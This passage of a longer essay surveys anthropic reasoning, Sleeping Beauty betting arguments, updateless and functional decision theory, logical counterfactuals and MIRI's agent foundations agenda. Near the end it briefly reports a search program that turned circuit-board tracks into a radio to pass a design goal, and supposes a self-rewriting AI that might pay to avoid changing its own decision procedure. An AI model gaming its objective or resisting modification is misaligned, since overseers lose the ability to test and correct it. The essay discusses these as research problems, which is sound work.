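But SIA's preference for worlds with more observers is hard to accept when nothing offsets it. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) imagines physicists with two remaining theories of the universe. Under one, the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers; under the other, a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists think the two equally likely and are preparing an experiment to decide between them. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the second theory is a trillion times more likely. The Doomsday argument can't offset this, since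 nobody knows their birth number among all the observers in the cosmos. Bostrom adds that a follower of SIA who gives any nonzero probability to an infinite universe with infinitely many observers must become certain of it. He rejects SIA for these reasons. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* finds the philosopher example unconvincing and argues that every rival to SIA leads to Doomsday-style conclusions. Each side's argument has a premise that the other can deny, which is how Chalmers describes philosophical disputes in general.

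### Why betting did not settle it

Philosophers often test probabilities with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers. The bookmaker sleeps and wakes on the same schedule as Beauty, so he never knows more than she does. On Sunday, he offers her a bet that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. At each awakening, he offers another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. He adds a few cents to every bet so that she isn't merely indifferent. If she takes them all, she loses about $5 on heads (−15 + 10) and about $5 on tails (15 − 10 − 10).

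Whether a halfer would accept the second bet depends on her decision theory, as Briggs explains and Frank Arntzenius had pointed out earlier. If Beauty follows CDT, she counts only the bet in front of her, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. If she follows EDT, she reasons that she will make the same choice at the other awakening, so tails would cost her $20, and she refuses.

Briggs then constructed a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. The Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and the bet at each awakening loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Again, anyone who takes them all loses about $5. The expected values of the two awakening bets, leaving out the few added cents, are as follows:

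| Beauty's views | Hitchcock's bet | Briggs's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer, CDT | $0: accepts | −$7.50: refuses |
| Thirder, CDT | −$3.33: refuses | −$3.33: refuses |
| Halfer, EDT | −$5: refuses | −$5: refuses |
| Thirder, EDT | −$10: refuses | $0: accepts |

Briggs proved that, under some reasonable assumptions, thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are safe from every Dutch book of this kind, because they accept the same bets. An observer therefore can't infer which probability someone holds from their bets without already knowing their decision theory. Briggs concludes that followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers, but also finds a reason to prefer the first combination. Adding irrelevant detail to the description of Beauty's situation can change a halfer's probabilities but not a thirder's.

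Others doubt that EDT rescues halfers. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (2008) objects that Beauty should judge a bet by what it will bring about, rather than by how good the news would be that she had taken it. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2017) describes a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which followers of EDT can be made to lose for certain, whether they are halfers or thirders.

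### Armstrong's alternative

Armstrong noticed that these arguments also assume winnings at one awakening are worth the same to Beauty as winnings at another. That is natural if she is one person with one bank account, but less so if two separate people each keep their own money, or if she doesn't care about a day she won't remember.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) addresses what Beauty and her copies should do, given what they value, and leaves open what they should believe. In one version of the problem, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads, or two identical people in separate rooms on tails. In each room, a dispenser sells a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. (Armstrong specifies an unconscious seller because a thorough altruist would otherwise care about the seller's profit too.) What is the most these people should pay for the coupon?

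Let the price be *x* pounds. The two people created on tails are identical and face the same choice, so either both buy or neither does. Suppose they want the largest total gain for everyone the machine creates. On heads, one person loses *x*. On tails, two people each gain 1 − *x*. The expected total is

½(−*x*) + ½ · 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

which is positive as long as *x* is below 2/3. If they want the highest average gain instead, two people who each gain 1 − *x* still have an average gain of 1 − *x*, and the expected value is

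½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

so they should buy only below 1/2. The first group pay what one would expect of thirders, who give tails a probability of 2/3, and the second group pay what one would expect of halfers. Yet the only probability in either calculation is the coin's 1/2. The groups differ in what they want, and they could agree about every fact.

People who give all their winnings to a single cause, such as a charity, behave like the first group, since two coupons raise twice as much as one. Selfish people are harder to classify. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that on heads the machine is equally likely to create either. If Beauty cares only about worlds where she exists, she has a 1/4 chance of existing alone and losing *x*, and a 1/2 chance of existing alongside Snow White and gaining 1 − *x*, so she will pay up to 2/3. But if she regards whoever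 exists on heads as herself, because that person would have the same mind, she will pay only up to 1/2.

The match between values and probabilities extends beyond these two prices. Suppose the buyers average over a wider population that includes people outside the experiment. The most they would pay is 50p with no outsiders and about 65p with ten, and it approaches 67p as the number of outsiders grows. Similarly, a larger reference class moves SSA's answers towards those of SIA. This apparent defect in a theory of probability has the same structure as a familiar difficulty with caring about averages, which is that the result depends on whom one includes.

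Armstrong supports these results with principles about choice. In the original story, Beauty can decide on Sunday how she will bet, and a consistent person keeps to such a plan if she remembers it and still wants the same things. The people created by the machine have no earlier time at which to plan, so Armstrong adds that how a choice came about shouldn't matter if the options, probabilities and payoffs are the same. For selfish copies, whose interests conflict, he also needs the principle that people should choose the same way in two situations if the possible joint decisions and their payoffs are the same.

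Armstrong extends the method to people who aren't identical through what he calls self-confirming linkings. If two copies both believe they will decide alike, they reason the same way and do decide alike, so the belief makes itself true. A shared belief that they will decide differently is false, because they still reason the same way. A follower of ADT adopts a self-confirming belief with anyone who will do the same, then picks the best choice given that belief. When the parties differ, they may disagree about which belief to adopt, since some linkings benefit one more than the other. Armstrong leaves that bargaining problem open.

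ADT gives the presumptuous philosopher's bets an ordinary explanation. Suppose the larger universe contains vastly more copies of the philosopher, and he adds up everyone's winnings. A bet on the larger universe wins money for a vast number of people if it is right and loses money for only a few if it is wrong, so he should accept very long odds. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher should accept only even odds, but his own analysis supports this for just one of the two kinds of selfishness. A philosopher who cares only about worlds where he exists should also bet heavily on the larger universe, so the strange behaviour remains in his case.

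The Doomsday argument becomes a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event with the same probability, say 1/2, occurs. If survival means a thousand times as many people, someone who cares about average wellbeing values the second coupon about 500 times as highly, because it can pay out even if humanity doesn't survive, and £1 raises the average much more in the smaller population. This preference looks like a bet on extinction, even though the person assigns survival the same probability as everyone else does.

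### What the method assumes and leaves out

ADT isn't neutral between decision theories. Suppose one of the people in the machine's rooms follows CDT and has made no earlier commitment. She treats the other person's decision as something she can't affect, so she considers only her own coupon, and the most she should pay for it is the probability she gives to tails. The dispute between SSA and SIA matters as much as ever for her, because that probability is 1/2 if she uses SSA and 2/3 if she uses SIA.

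Armstrong grants that a follower of CDT could object to linked decisions. He replies that such a person would still want other people, and her own future copies, to decide this way. This reply is persuasive for Beauty on Sunday, who can bind herself in advance, but less so for someone who has just come into existence and never agreed to anything. Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, so anyone who rejects the updateless approach has a reason to reject ADT too.

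Even someone who accepts the bets may want to know how surprised Beauty should be if a researcher shows her the coin and it is heads, when she has no money on it. Armstrong argues that this question is ambiguous. A person whose probabilities are accurate is right half the time about things she gives a probability of 1/2, but "half the time" could mean half of the awakenings or half of the experiments. He also points out that our ancestors never had to cope with duplication, so we have no reason to trust our intuitions about it.

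That is a fair reply where there are copies, but many anthropic questions involve none. *anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* argues that in such cases, including the origin of life and the Doomsday argument, people can update on evidence in the ordinary way, and that the results agree with SIA. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, likewise holds that the inferences are not specific to observers and apply to anything that reaches us through a selection process. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, discusses the practical question of whether a past without a catastrophe that wiped out all life is weaker evidence about the risk than it seems, since nobody could ever find such a catastrophe in their own past. An insurer or a government that asks this wants to know what the evidence supports, and its concern for copies of itself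 is irrelevant.

### Beliefs that don't depend on values

The most direct defence of anthropic probabilities is DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), which responds to the common complaint that combining EDT with SIA counts the same thing twice. In the coupon example, someone who combines them and wants to maximise the total gain gives tails a probability of 2/3 and also doubles the gain on tails, because her copy will buy too. Her expected value at price *x* is ⅓(−*x*) + ⅔ · 2(1 − *x*), so she buys at any price below 80p. But by the odds before the toss, buying at prices above 67p loses money on average.

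DiGiovanni replies that the two factors are different, since one is how likely tails is and the other is how much follows from her choice if the coin landed tails. If she can commit beforehand, EDT recommends committing to the plan that looks best at that point. If she can't, she has to act on her current beliefs, which rule out some of the worlds a planner would have considered.

DiGiovanni's main argument is that a person's beliefs about the world shouldn't depend on their decision theory or how altruistic they are. Someone who gives up SIA to avoid double counting must accept it again if they switch from EDT to CDT. People don't treat other beliefs this way; a doctor who becomes more generous has no reason to revise a diagnosis. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) shows how far beliefs can be adjusted to suit a decision theory. It investigates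 whether some rule for anthropic belief would lead followers of CDT to the plan that looked best beforehand, and it allows those beliefs to depend on the agent's policy, but not on the agent's values.

Refusing to update can also be costly. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, ten people are in a room with their eyes closed. God tosses a coin, then puts a red jacket on one of them, chosen at random, if it lands heads, or on all ten if it lands tails. Everyone in red may take a deal that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone who cares only about her own money and doesn't count her red jacket as evidence will think heads and tails equally likely and accept. But before the toss, she had only a 1/20 chance of winning the $5 and a 1/2 chance of losing the $1. A follower of ADT could avoid this by planning before the toss, so the example counts against ignoring the evidence and then choosing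 act by act, not against ADT.

DiGiovanni also offers a reason for updating that doesn't involve bets. On this account, how strongly your experience supports a hypothesis depends on how likely you were to exist if it were true, and how likely you were, given that you existed, to be someone with this experience. If you would have existed whichever hypothesis were true, the result is SSA with a broad reference class. If a larger population made your existence more likely, the result is SIA. This doesn't settle the dispute between SSA and SIA, but it reduces it to the question of how likely you were to exist under each hypothesis.

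One reader raised two objections to this. The first was that the second awakening can be counted in the probability or in the payoff, but not in both. The reader compared this to mixing purple paint, where you can add the red before or after the blue, but adding it both times gives the wrong colour. DiGiovanni answered that a theory of belief and a theory of choice aren't two ways of doing the same thing. The second objection was that DiGiovanni had simply assumed that "I" was equally likely to be any of the observers. This is harder to answer, because DiGiovanni had called that view only a plausible alternative.

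Wei Dai raised a different worry, that agents who can modify themselves will often have reasons to stop updating, so in the long run almost nobody would be reasoning in the supposedly correct way. DiGiovanni replied that those agents will be following commitments their earlier selves made, and that people today have made no such commitments. Dai remained unsure, partly because people don't follow a fixed decision theory and might decide to act as if their younger selves had made the commitment.

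### A technique or a change of subject?

In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni describes a friend who feels strongly that he should play an unfamiliar dice game and therefore assigns probabilities that make it profitable. Philosophers who choose an anthropic probability because it leads to attractive bets do something similar. Armstrong mostly avoids this, since he doesn't adjust any probabilities and argues from principles about choice. But he also counts ADT's agreement with intuition in its favour, and DiGiovanni distrusts that kind of evidence.

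ADT gives people a reusable method. They state what each agent values, work out which decisions must go together, and compare plans using the ordinary probabilities. A halfer and a thirder who agree on those inputs will calculate the same price, and they can check it by simulating a million tosses. The method also exposed an assumption about the value of a copy's winnings that earlier betting arguments had relied on, often without stating it. This is progress for someone who has to program many copies of an agent and already knows what they are supposed to achieve.

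Someone who doesn't know whether they care about totals or averages has exchanged one hard question for another, because philosophers also disagree about that. The exchange may still help, since the person can now use arguments from ethics that seemed irrelevant to a coin toss. Bostrom's physicists gain much less, because they want to know how many observers the universe contains and can't find out by deciding how much to care about them.

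## Decision theory, anthropics and logical uncertainty as one tangle

Someone who follows ADT carries out their part of the best overall plan without working out which copy they are. In 1997, economists had come across a reason to decide this way in a puzzle about one person with a bad memory. People who later tried to state a general rule behind such answers found that they also needed a theory of uncertainty about mathematics.

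### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call this the paradox of the absentminded driver.

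He can't plan to pass one exit and take the next, but he can plan to continue with some probability *p* at any exit he reaches, for instance by rolling a die. He then gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is largest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, and tossing a coin at each exit is worth 1.25.

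Now suppose he has reached an exit, and let α be the probability he gives to its being the first. If he will continue with probability *p* both here and at any later exit, he expects

α(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α)(*p* + 4(1 − *p*)),

which is largest at *p* = (7α − 3)/6α. A driver who follows the plan reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so α is 0.6 and the best *p* is now 1/3. He has learned nothing on the road that he didn't know in the bar, and he wants the same things, yet he seems to have a reason to exit twice as often as he planned. If he always acted on it, he would average 1 instead of 4/3.

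The game theorists Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency. They argued that the driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him, and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he continues at the other exit with probability 2/3. If he is at the first exit, he gains 2 on average by continuing (a one-third chance of 4 and a two-thirds chance of 1). If he is at the second, he loses 3 by continuing. The probability that he is at the first exit is 0.6, and that he is at the second is 0.4, so the expected gain and loss cancel and he has no reason to abandon the plan. This is CDT with a thirder's probabilities, one of the two pairings that Briggs found safe from Dutch books.

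Wei Dai discussed their solution in a 2009 post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. A reader noticed that α depends on *p*, and that accounting for this changes the recalculated answer to about 0.53. The reader added that 0.53 is also wrong, because the sum counts the payoff from a trip past both exits twice, though the driver receives it only once. People make the same objection to combining EDT with SIA.

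Dai wondered why Aumann and his colleagues hadn't told the driver simply to carry out the plan he made in the bar. Their rule gives no answer if he can't randomize, because under it he should exit here if he would continue at the other exit, and continue here if he would exit there. He can still easily find the best plan, which is to always continue.

### Paying after the coin has landed

In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov published *Counterfactual Mugging*, a harder case in which the chooser, unlike the driver, gains information between planning and acting. Omega, an honest being who can predict people's choices, tells you it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and you hadn't heard of the game before the toss.

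Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½(−$100) + ½($10,000) = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Judged from where you stand, paying is a loss of $100. Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse, though, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, both would have agreed to the deal if somebody had offered it in advance.

Readers tried to find everyday versions of the case. In one, a lottery has two tickets left and a $10,000 prize. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys you a ticket for $100, and it loses. Most people would pay Bob back, but they also have to go on living next door to him, and that reason to pay doesn't apply with Omega.

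Another reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability *r* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − *r*) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*r*, so refusing is better once *r* is above about one third. Defenders of paying answered that Omega is standing in front of you and No-mega isn't. But someone who judges policies from before the toss can't use that fact to change the odds, so their answer depends on how likely each being seemed beforehand.

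### Choosing a policy

Dai's UDT supplies a general rule for such cases. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the August 2009 post that introduced it, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an algorithm that knows its own source code. The algorithm receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. The world is a larger program that runs this algorithm in one or more places, perhaps including the mind of a predictor. The algorithm considers how the whole program would run given each possible output. It may be unsure which program the world is, but it assigns weights to the candidate programs in advance and doesn't revise them when an input arrives.

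In the 2009 version, the algorithm looked for the best output to the input it had received. Dai later changed this so that it looks for the best complete policy, meaning a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy *f* as

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*).

The sum is over the possible histories *E* of the world. U(*E*) is how good a history is, and M(*f*, *E*) is how likely that history is if the algorithm implements the policy *f*. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest total and returns the output it prescribes for the input actually received.

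In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying has the higher total, so a follower of UDT pays. In the driver's case, the input includes a random number, and the best policy is to exit on a third of the possible numbers. Finding this policy doesn't require the probability of being at the first exit. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) applies the same idea to Sleeping Beauty: until you learn which day it is, "You're all your copies at once."

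An agent that follows UDT can still learn from experience. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm must state a probability that the next ball is red, and it gets a score for accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those remaining, which is 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. Ordinary updating gives the same answer. The two methods recommend different choices when a choice made after one observation affects what happens in worlds where the observation was different.

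Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, separate two ideas in UDT: choosing policies instead of single acts, and treating a choice as setting the algorithm's output everywhere it runs. They illustrate the need for the second idea with two identical programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A follower of CDT gives the other program some fixed probability *p* of cooperating, expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, and so defects. Both programs then get 1. But identical programs can't choose differently, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each.

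### When the coin is a digit of pi

In September 2009, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin with a fact of arithmetic. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, which is even, and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid if it were even.

If you have no idea what the digit is when you choose your policy, the calculation is the same as before and paying is worth $4,950. If you have already worked out that the digit is even, paying is worth −$100. With a coin, it is natural to judge the policy from just before the toss, but the digit was never undecided, so what counts as "beforehand" depends on how much arithmetic you had done. Under standard probability theory, you should have been certain of the digit all along.

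*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) shows the difficulty more clearly. If you think today that the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, you probably want an AI you write today to pay later, despite having a proof that the digit is even. To the AI, this is like a demand for money on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4. If it refuses, it abandons the policy that looked best at the start, but if it pays, it acts on ignorance that a calculation could have removed.

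When the digit is odd, Omega also has to work out what you would have done if it were even. Nesov suggested that Omega could edit your program so that the part that checks whether the digit is even gives the opposite answer, then run it. Dai asked how this would work if the fact to be reversed were that 0 is even. So much of a reasoner's knowledge depends on that fact that it is unclear what to edit, or what would remain. Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what you would do if such a fact were different, so the outcome depends on how Omega happens to compute it. Omega avoids this difficulty if it only has to work out what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was even, because it can run your program with that message as input.

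Commenters on the 2012 post tried to supply a rule. When the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay" are both trivially true, so one commenter proposed that Omega go by whichever has the shorter proof. Dai objected that the digit itself might have a very short proof, and saw no reason why the agent should lose money because of that. Another participant concluded that stating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) records an attempt to score whole mathematical theories by how likely they are to pass a randomly chosen test of consistency. That attempt ran into trouble at the same point, where Omega has to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

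The question also matters without Omega. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Dai (2012) considers two parties who want to build an AI that serves them both. They can fix the weight of each party's wishes now, but they will probably learn mathematical facts later that show the weights were wrong. Or they can let the AI set the weights once it knows those facts, but this may leave one party much worse off than if they had fixed the weights now.

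### What if the algorithm returned something else?

To use UDT, an algorithm has to compare what would happen if it returned different outputs. At most one of these outputs is possible, because a deterministic program has only one output for a given input. That output is a mathematical fact, and a statement about what would follow if such a fact were different is called a logical counterfactual. Assigning probabilities to digits of pi doesn't provide a way to evaluate these statements.

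*Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the simplest case, the five-and-ten problem. A program must choose between $5 and $10. It has access to its own code, searches for proofs about how much it would get from each choice, and takes the option with the higher proven payoff. Suppose it found a proof of the statement "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing." It would then take the $5. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so "if I take $10, I get nothing" would be true. The whole statement is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement. So the proof exists, and a program that finds it first will take the $5 without making a logical mistake.

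Soares and Fallenstein describe a way to avoid this. The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and makes the first choice it can prove leads to the outcome under consideration. If it could prove that it wouldn't take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a contradiction. It would then take the $10, contrary to the proof. So no such proof exists as long as arithmetic is consistent.

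But this works only when the algorithm is reasoning about itself. Suppose it has to work out the best choice for a much simpler program that always picks "low". It can prove that the simple program doesn't pick "medium", so it can prove that picking "medium" would have the best outcome, and it may recommend "medium" when "high" is better. The method also has to determine whether any proof exists, which no program can do, and it fails when chance events make it impossible to prove what will follow.

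One might instead let the agent try each option occasionally and learn from the results. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program for which this could fail. It almost always makes the worse choice, and makes the better one only when a cosmic ray has damaged its hardware. In its records, the better choice will coincide with damage, so the program may avoid that choice. *Embedded Agency* also argues that forced exploration can fail, and adds that the right answers look easy only from outside. A person who writes down the five-and-ten problem can substitute one program for another and see which gets more money, but the program can't view itself from outside in this way.

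### Functional decision theory and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, brought these ideas to academic philosophers. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) considers which output of their decision procedure would have the best results, not which physical act would. The mathematics comes from Pearl. A follower of CDT compares values of *do*(act = *a*), and a follower of FDT chooses the *a* that maximizes

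E[V | *do*(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)],

where V is the value of the outcome, P the chooser's probabilities, *x* what they have observed, and G a diagram of what depends on what. The diagram includes mathematical dependence. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither causes the other's answer, and FDT treats a good predictor and the person predicted in the same way.

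A follower of FDT therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But suppose smoking and cancer are correlated only because a lesion causes both. The lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so a follower of FDT who enjoys smoking will smoke, as a follower of CDT would. A follower of EDT also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion.

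FDT also gives exact advice about blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a program that will otherwise do $1,000,000 of damage to both parties, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A follower of CDT pays once the program is running, which makes them worth blackmailing. A follower of FDT compares the policies of paying and refusing. Refusing is better if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from people who refuse less than 0.1% of the time, and paying is better if her error rate is higher. At an error rate of 0.09%, for example, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 she demands.

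All of this assumes that we already have the diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how to construct one from observation, and call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. So they give a usable notation for logical counterfactuals but don't explain how to find them.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* objects to the standard by which FDT's proponents judge theories. One of its examples is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. If you see that both are full, taking both gets you $1,000 more for certain. Schwarz thinks this is the rational choice, even though most people who take both boxes find the large one empty. He also imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably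 not exist, so under FDT he should have them even though he will be miserable. A follower of CDT in his place would have a better life.

William MacAskill published a more extreme case in 2019. You choose between a left-hand box, which contains a bomb that will kill you if you take the box, and a right-hand box, which costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box, and she left a note saying so. A follower of FDT takes the left-hand box. MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein had themselves raised a related difficulty, that a theory that relies on finding copies of an algorithm needs a way to recognize a copy written in an unfamiliar programming language.

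Defenders reply that people who would go left almost never meet the bomb, so a policy of going left saves $100 at a risk of death far smaller than the risks people take for much less. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for what they will do, not for their theory of rationality, so the test is fair. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness.

Both sides can appeal to results. Among people who see two full boxes, those who take both leave with more, but those who would take only one do better on average across everyone who enters the game. Schwarz's example of the unhappy father-to-be raises the same issue, since many followers of CDT in such families would never have been born. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT gets people more of what they want, which is true if one averages over everyone who might face the problem. They and Schwarz disagree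 about whether to average this way.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts the complaint that FDT "is not playing the same game" as CDT or EDT, and proposes describing FDT as a way of cooperating with one's past self, without changing its advice. This makes paying Omega easier to understand, but the driver and the blackmail victim may never have had a past self who agreed to anything. Demski (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, defends a stricter standard, under which a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem.

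### What is still open

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai suggests that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this work as a source of new problems rather than FDT as an advance. Several of the seven problems it lists have already come up in this history. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a logical counterfactual, or knows how to stay updateless about logical facts. Humans don't have access to their own source code, so it is unclear how they could work out which other people's decisions correlate with their own.

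Two of the problems concern values. UDT assigns value to whole histories of the world, so it cannot represent someone who cares especially about one copy because they are that copy, as people seem to. Armstrong's results suggest that different answers to Sleeping Beauty are different preferences, and if so, we need to explain where those preferences come from.

The others arise when agents deal with one another. Suppose that 95% of a population follow UDT and 5% follow CDT, nobody can tell who is who, and people meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The UDT followers average 1.9 if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so they cooperate. The CDT followers defect and average 2.9. Yudkowsky and Soares said they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, and this looks like a candidate.

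Being good at prediction can be a disadvantage too. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a person and a program each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. The person writes 9 without thinking hard, confident that the program will predict this. The program does, and its best response is to write 1. If both players understand this, each has a reason to commit before learning what the other will do. But if both commit to 9, they get nothing.

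Proposals for logical counterfactuals continue to meet objections. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* considers a proposal to work out what an agent would do if a digit of pi were 7 by looking for the most similar agents that believe the digit is 7. The paper points out that a random search through possible AI agents could turn up malicious ones.

### A common core or a common framing?

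The case for a common core is that one change, judging policies instead of acts, deals with the absent-minded driver, counterfactual mugging, the identical programs and Sleeping Beauty's bets. These had looked like separate problems about memory, chance, cooperation and self-location, respectively.

Others found the main ideas independently, which counts against the suspicion that the people discussing them on LessWrong chose puzzles to suit their theory. Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher David Gauthier with advocating the choice of overall policies in 1994, and Wolfgang Spohn with the idea of treating a choice as the output of an algorithm. Academics also connected the absent-minded driver problem with the Sleeping Beauty problem. A catalogue entry for *On the interpretation of decision problems with imperfect recall* lists a later paper called "Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded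 driver".

The link with logical uncertainty comes more from how the problem was framed. Neither Piccione and Rubinstein nor Aumann and his colleagues needed a theory of what would follow if a mathematical fact were false. The need arose when Dai asked for a rule that a program with access to its own code could follow in any world, and suggested that the default setting be a multiverse in which every mathematical structure exists. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) argues that a simple lesson about policies can easily be separated from the rest of the theory. AI designers have a practical reason to ask for the more general rule, but asking for it joins problems that an economist can keep separate.

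Being able to detach the lesson also answers the worry that no piece of the tangle can be solved alone. When a problem's description states what each policy would lead to, as it does for the driver, anyone can compare policies without a theory of logical counterfactuals. There is less support for the hope that one insight will solve the whole tangle. MIRI's work on logical induction later supplied the kind of probabilities that Dai had assumed in 2009, but knowing how likely a digit is to be even doesn't tell anyone what would have happened if it were odd. Logical counterfactuals were still on Dai's list of open problems in 2023.

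People who took the problem-first approach found a method that carries over from one puzzle to others, and several of their lines of work then got stuck on the same obstacle. Knowing this is useful if the obstacle can be overcome, but Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that questions about logical counterfactuals are even meaningful.

They also considered leaving the problem to the AI, as someone who favours the capacity-first approach might. An AI that follows CDT and can rewrite itself will fix part of the flaw. If it expects to be copied and to then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, it will rewrite itself beforehand to cooperate. But suppose a blackmailer already has the AI's original code and will use it to predict whether the AI would pay. The AI reasons that it can no longer affect the code the blackmailer has, so it sees no benefit in rewriting itself to refuse, and might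 even pay to avoid such a rewrite. This is an example of Dai's fear that a reasoner that starts with a slightly wrong decision theory may stay wrong.

An AI that could reason about decision theory as philosophers do, instead of judging every change by causal decision theory (CDT), might escape CDT's flaws. Its designers could ask it to work out which decision theory people would choose if they had more time to think. But they would first have to trust it to do this well, and Soares and Fallenstein doubted that anyone yet understands decision theory well enough to ensure that it would.

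## MIRI's agent foundations program

MIRI's agent foundations program was the largest organised attempt to make progress directly on problems like these. It was MIRI's main focus from 2013 until about 2017, and a team there continued the work until 2024. The researchers looked for mathematical descriptions of ideal reasoning and choice, and their topics included UDT and logical counterfactuals. The program is a useful trial of the problem-first approach because it had a paid staff, a published agenda and outside reviewers, which few attempts to answer philosophical questions have had.

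### The agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the plan. They expected AI systems to become better than people at reasoning in general. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to make the agent cooperate when its programmers correct their mistakes. Four of their six research topics concern the first question:

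- realistic world-models, or how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself;
- decision theory;
- logical uncertainty;
- Vingean reflection, or how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than it is.

The other two topics are designs that tolerate human error and ways for a machine to learn what to value.

Soares and Fallenstein gave an example of why testing a system isn't enough. A search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this trick in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. A much more intelligent system might find stranger tricks after passing every test, so its designers would also need to understand what problem it was solving and why they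 should expect it to succeed.

Soares and Fallenstein's model for this kind of understanding was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who understands the ideal can explain why a shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for intelligence in general.

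MIRI's researchers chose these problems for four reasons. The problems seemed tractable, few other people were working on them, solutions would help make AI safe rather than just more capable, and the researchers thought that people could not safely leave these problems to AI. They left out methods for proving that software is correct, which they considered crucial, because many others already worked on those.

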